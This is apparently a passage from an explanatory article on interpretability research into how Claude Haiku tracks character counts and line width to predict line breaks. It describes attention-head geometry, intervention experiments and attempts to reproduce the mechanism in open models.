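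Each head makes a crude estimate. For the first s tokens of a line, it attends only to the last line break. It then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens, until the line break no longer gets any. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's output corresponds to about 4s characters at first and 4(s + r) later. With s = 4 and r = 8, for example, the estimate rises from about 16 characters to about 48. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

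A single first-layer head's output moves along an almost straight line, so the curve has to come from several heads. For example, if one head's output grows to the right over the first 40 characters and another's grows upwards over the next 40, their sum turns at character 40. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

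Ten atoms tile the resulting curve. At the word "called" in the example, two are active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other for 45 to 65. Atoms for larger counts cover wider ranges. The activations rebuilt from these ten atoms alone closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks near each atom. Dictionaries of different sizes tiled the curve in nearly the same way, although some atoms split according to line width. This is evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary would use ever more atoms to represent one manifold.

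### Why the curve ripples

The curve winds because it has to keep 150 counts distinguishable in only a few dimensions. To see why this produces ripples, imagine that the counts lie on a closed loop, which avoids the complication of endpoints. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest waves of a Fourier series. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak and the model has five dimensions, the cosine similarity of two counts at an angle θ on the loop is

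(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

This is 1 for identical counts and falls to 0 at 72 degrees. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall "ringing", and it appears as ripples in a plot of the curve.

With only three dimensions, the similarity is (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, which doesn't reach 0 until 120 degrees. A small step along the loop also moves the vector 1.7 times as far in five dimensions as in three. More dimensions therefore make nearby counts easier to tell apart, but they take up space that other features could use.

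The similarities between Haiku's count vectors show this ringing. The fact that PCA can produce waves from any smooth data doesn't explain it. In a random walk, for example, the similarity to a given point never becomes positive again after turning negative. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. These models show that ripples are an efficient solution, but not that training produced them because they are efficient.

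### Rotating the count onto the line width

An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier position. The larger their dot product, the more attention the earlier position gets. Haiku has boundary heads that form the query from the character count and the key from the line width. Their weights rotate the curve representing one quantity relative to the curve representing the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

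On a single circle, we can put count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk. If the head turns the count forward by ωε, the dot product is

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. Suppose that a full turn takes 150 characters and ε is 8. The example has 50 − 42 = 8 characters remaining, so the result is 1. With 20 remaining, it is still 0.88. On a second circle that turns twice as fast, it would be 0.54, so further dimensions make the head more selective. A single number line couldn't do this, because multiplying i by k gives a result that simply grows with both.

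The head's weights match this account. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width directions was at most about 0.25, and was highest when the two numbers were equal. After multiplication by a boundary head's weights, the highest similarities were close to 1, and each count matched best with a larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

Such a rotation is possible for a curve made of sine and cosine waves, but not for most winding curves, because no linear map slides them along themselves. Haiku's count curve is close to the sine and cosine kind, since these waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

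One boundary head isn't enough, because its output can be about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates these values.

### Comparing the space left with the next word

About 90% of the way through the model, the characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we simplify each subspace to one axis and write the characters remaining first, "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 5). The line needs a break when the length exceeds the characters remaining, so a straight boundary separates "aluminum", where the length minus the characters remaining is 2, from "tin", where it is −3.

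The real curves bend moderately, but a flat boundary in three dimensions still worked well. On real text, positions that needed a line break scored higher than positions that didn't 91% of the time. This shows that a linear decision is possible, but not that Haiku uses this particular boundary. Gurnee and colleagues also found atoms that become active only when the likely next word is too long to fit on the line. One of these atoms had the most influence in the example's graph of how atoms affected each other and the output.

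### Interventions and misleading characters

Removing the count subspace from an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining had the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count at the end of the example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Making the edit only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Editing the number of characters remaining also changed whether it did.

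The researchers also used the mechanism to mislead the model by changing only its input text. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

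Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability of a line break more. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers predicted the failure from what the heads do in other texts.

### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

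Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how well several models predicted the line breaks and represented the count:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | R² of the best linear probe | Variance in three components |
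|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |

Pythia 410M did much better than GPT-2 XL, which is larger, so T-Tech suggests that training data matters more than size.

The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had atoms that peaked at particular counts. But three components captured most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18 depending on the model, whereas in Haiku a probe already worked almost perfectly after the first two layers.

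In three models, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters. T-Tech points out that this matches the 150-character lines, but PCA often produces slow waves that fit whatever range researchers measure. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* extended the range to 300 characters in Llama 3.1 8B and found no second turn, and the R² of an ideal helix fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The curve is helix-like over one turn but doesn't repeat with a fixed period.

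The same paper tested whether Llama uses the curve. Removing the top three principal components in layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions of the fitted helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. Llama therefore depends on the subspace that PCA found, and the fitted helix doesn't capture everything Llama uses.

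Training Llama to make its count representation more like an ideal helix lowered its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, without any training on where lines should break. Training it only to make the count readable along one direction worked almost as well, with an error of 7.9 characters. So most of the improvement came from making the count easier to read, and the helical shape added little.

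*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest match to the boundary heads. When Llama 3.1 70B was asked to write sentences of a given number of words, the combined output of three attention heads grew as the sentence neared its end. In text containing random strings of equal length, the same heads compared the current position with the length of earlier strings. Both quantities lay on curves, and the heads' weights aligned the two curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

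Dunefsky and colleagues also showed that Llama uses the stored length. When they replaced the activations at the ends of two earlier strings with those from shorter strings, Llama predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' outputs also indicated when tweets, DNA sequences and table cells were about to end. These results are good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to line breaks or to Haiku.

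Not every ordered quantity has this geometry. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three models. They found tiled curves when a token's identity was enough to determine the quantity locally. Quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Character counts also require combining information across positions, yet they form a clean curve, so this distinction can't fully explain when such curves form.

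### What the trace adds and leaves open

Editing Llama's ring of months changes its answers to calendar questions, but that experiment alone could not show that the model adds on other circles. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues examined the weights that connect one representation to the next, so they could explain how the model uses the curve. The explanation also let them correctly predict, after finding one boundary head, that there had to be others with different offsets.

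The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then found with sparse dictionaries that the model represents line width separately from character count. Describing the mechanism by its geometry was much simpler than listing many interacting dictionary atoms.

The trace is incomplete. Changing the count changes the line-break prediction, but this would also happen if some of the information bypassed the boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. They also left open what happens when the width changes within a document, or when the next word has several tokens or several plausible alternatives of different lengths.

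We also don't know whether Haiku treats the count as continuous. Probes for the count had a typical error of five characters, so activations for neighbouring counts probably overlap, unlike the separate clusters for weekdays. Moving an early activation gradually from one count to the next would show whether later layers respond smoothly or in steps.

Line breaking is also an unusually easy task to trace. The correct count is always known, and researchers can generate as many examples as they need. Haiku also does the task very well, which Gurnee and colleagues suspect is why the mechanism is so clear. They expect the geometric approach to be much harder to apply to concepts without a known numerical value.
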